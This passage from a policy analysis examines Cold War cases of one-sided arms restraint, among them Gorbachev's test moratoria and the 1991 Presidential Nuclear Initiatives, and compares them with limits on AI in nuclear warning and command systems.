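Gorbachev had given up nuclear testing, which his generals valued, while the United States continued to benefit from it. Good information about the United States made this imbalance harder to ignore. Gorbachev could also end the pause easily because his test sites and scientists were still in place.

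The pause brought some lasting benefits. In 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences let a private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site. Soviet officials had long resisted monitoring on their territory. The two governments opened formal talks on testing in November 1987, and in 1988 each measured an explosion at the other's site.

Gorbachev tried again on 5 October 1991 with a one-year pause in nuclear testing. This time Congress imposed an American pause the following year. The U.S. State Department reported in 2023 that the United States had carried out no nuclear explosive tests since 1992. The country instead maintained its warheads through a scientific programme, and the laboratory directors found each year that they did not need to test. A similar Soviet offer had very different results once the Cold War was over and the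 United States needed tests less.

### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

The second pause was part of a much larger exchange of arms reductions. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate all its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons, short-range weapons meant for battlefield use. It would also take tactical nuclear weapons off surface ships and attack submarines. Bush said he would do this whatever Moscow did, but he invited Gorbachev to take similar steps.

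Bush had telephoned Gorbachev before announcing the US cuts, according to History News Network's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts*, a summary of documents that the National Security Archive released in 2016. Gorbachev called back on 5 October with cuts that matched Bush's and in some cases went further. Yeltsin confirmed and extended the Soviet pledges in January 1992. Together, the announcements became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

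Both governments had reasons of their own to act. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, write that negotiations would have taken too long and that Washington feared losing track of Soviet warheads as the country broke apart. Moscow had the same fear, and militants in Azerbaijan had already tried to seize nuclear weapons. The internal Soviet papers in the 2016 release also include estimates of how much money the cuts would save.

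Some of the concessions were smaller than they looked. Gorbachev also promised to take 503 long-range missiles off alert, but the Soviet Union had already deactivated some of them, according to an American intelligence paper from that month reproduced in The Black Vault's *Gorbachev’s Response to the US Nuclear Initiative*. In the Bush administration, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had proposed eliminating all tactical weapons at sea, but civilian officials at the Pentagon insisted on storing many of the warheads for sea-launched cruise missiles. The United States did not decide to retire those warheads until 2010.

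American intelligence doubted that Gorbachev could carry out his pledges. In a November 1991 paper excerpted by the Center for History and New Media, the CIA estimated that the pledges would eliminate almost 75 percent of Soviet tactical warheads and predicted that Moscow would ask for American help. Both countries missed their deadlines. The United States finished in 2003, and Sokov and Potter think Russia probably finished a few years later. Sokov and Potter estimate that the two countries together removed at least 25,000 weapons, more than under any treaty.

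No outsider can confirm how much Russia cut. Moscow says it reduced its tactical arsenal by 75 percent, but it never published the starting number. An unofficial estimate puts that number at almost 22,000 warheads, in which case a 75 percent cut would leave about 5,500. A Russian general said in 2007 that the original pledges required only a 64 percent cut, which would leave about 7,900, or 2,400 more.

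The wording also caused trouble. Both sides had promised to move some weapons to "central storage", which the Americans took to mean sites far from the ships and aircraft that could carry the weapons. The Russians took it to mean any site run by the defence ministry's nuclear custodians, including some at naval bases. "Meaningful human control" is less concrete than a storage site, so governments could easily disagree about what it means too.

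In 2004 Russia said it was no longer bound by the initiatives, though the reductions seem to have continued. A Russian general said in 2007 that Russia had eliminated its warheads for ground-launched weapons, and in 2018 Russia said the initiatives remained "fully relevant". But in 2020 the United States concluded that Russia still had warheads for two short-range ground-launched missiles. The two governments had not seriously discussed the matter since the mid-2000s.

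Sokov and Potter still judge the initiatives a success and argue that changes in the political climate did not undo the cuts. Critics doubt that the United States gained from them. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) covers the initiatives in a feature on the "pernicious effects" of arms control on extended deterrence, the promise to defend allies with nuclear weapons.

Attempts to repeat the method went less well. In 2001 President George W. Bush proposed deep cuts without a formal agreement, but Vladimir Putin wanted a treaty, and they settled on a very short one. In 2013 President Barack Obama suggested that both countries cut their deployed strategic warheads by about a third through a joint declaration. Russia refused to go lower unless the talks also covered missile defence and long-range conventional weapons.

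### Why some restraint lasted

The table puts the same questions to each case.

| Case | Who held back | What the rival did | What the restrained state knew | How long it lasted | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter | United States | Built a partly automatic retaliation system | Little in public before 1993 | No American equivalent is known | Submarines and airborne commanders met the same need |
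| Germ weapons | United States | Expanded a secret programme | Suspicions from 1979; the scale from 1989 | Since 1969 | Germs added little to nuclear weapons |
| Test moratorium | Soviet Union | Kept testing | Almost everything | Less than 19 months | The military cost grew and the United States did not respond |
| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives | United States first, then the Soviet Union and Russia | Made similar cuts | Broad trends, but no reliable Russian totals | Most of the cuts have held; Russia's compliance is in dispute | Both wanted fewer weapons to guard and pay for |

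In the two cases where the United States held back alone, it had other means of deterring an attack. It gave up biological weapons because it had nuclear weapons, and it could do without a dead hand because it had submarines and airborne command posts. The Soviet Union had no good substitute for nuclear testing when it stopped testing in 1985, and it abandoned its restraint soonest. This fits the earlier model, in which one-sided restraint is stable when the restrained state would gain little by copying its rival.

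The four cases offer some support for each of the three views of what a restrained state should do. Gorbachev's first moratorium best supports the view that one-sided limits will collapse. The germ weapons case best supports restraint that does not depend on the rival. The initiatives support inviting a rival to follow, but Bush made his cuts without waiting for Moscow to agree, and a strictly reciprocal policy would have required him to wait.

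These four cases were chosen because they are well documented, so they cannot show how often restraint works. All four involve the same two countries, and two took place partly or wholly while the Soviet Union was collapsing. In every case, the state that restrained itself could still have destroyed its rival with the weapons it kept, so the cases offer little guidance for a state with vulnerable forces, such as Pakistan or North Korea.

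### How AI in nuclear command is different

Biological weapons are the closest match for the difficulty of inspecting software. The equipment that grows vaccine cultures can also grow anthrax, and a convincing civilian organisation hid the Soviet programme for years. The programme still needed laboratories, test ranges and thousands of staff, and one leak killed people in a large city. An AI model that warns of attacks needs far fewer people and facilities, and its mistakes might never be seen outside the command centre. Nuclear tests and warheads are poorer comparisons because a test shakes the ground and a warhead takes time and special facilities to dismantle.

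AI also changes faster than germ weapons did. Nixon's advisers judged germ weapons by the biology of 1969. Scientists learned to splice genes a few years later, and the Soviet programme set out to use the new methods. The United States kept to its decision because nuclear weapons still deterred a large attack. A government that keeps AI out of its warning centres because today's models are unreliable would have to review that decision much more often, and better models could remove its original reason for restraint.

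Restraint is harder to maintain and to check when the technology comes from commercial suppliers. AI can arrive in any software purchase or update, so a state that bars it has to keep looking for it. By contrast, the Pentagon did not receive improved anthrax through routine commercial purchases, and the American navy could take its tactical nuclear weapons off a ship and know that they were gone.

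These earlier cases differ most from limits on AI in what the restrained state gives up. Germ weapons, nuclear tests and battlefield warheads did not help a leader decide whether an attack was real, but AI in a warning centre might. Perimeter is the closest precedent, if it did give Soviet leaders time to doubt an alarm.
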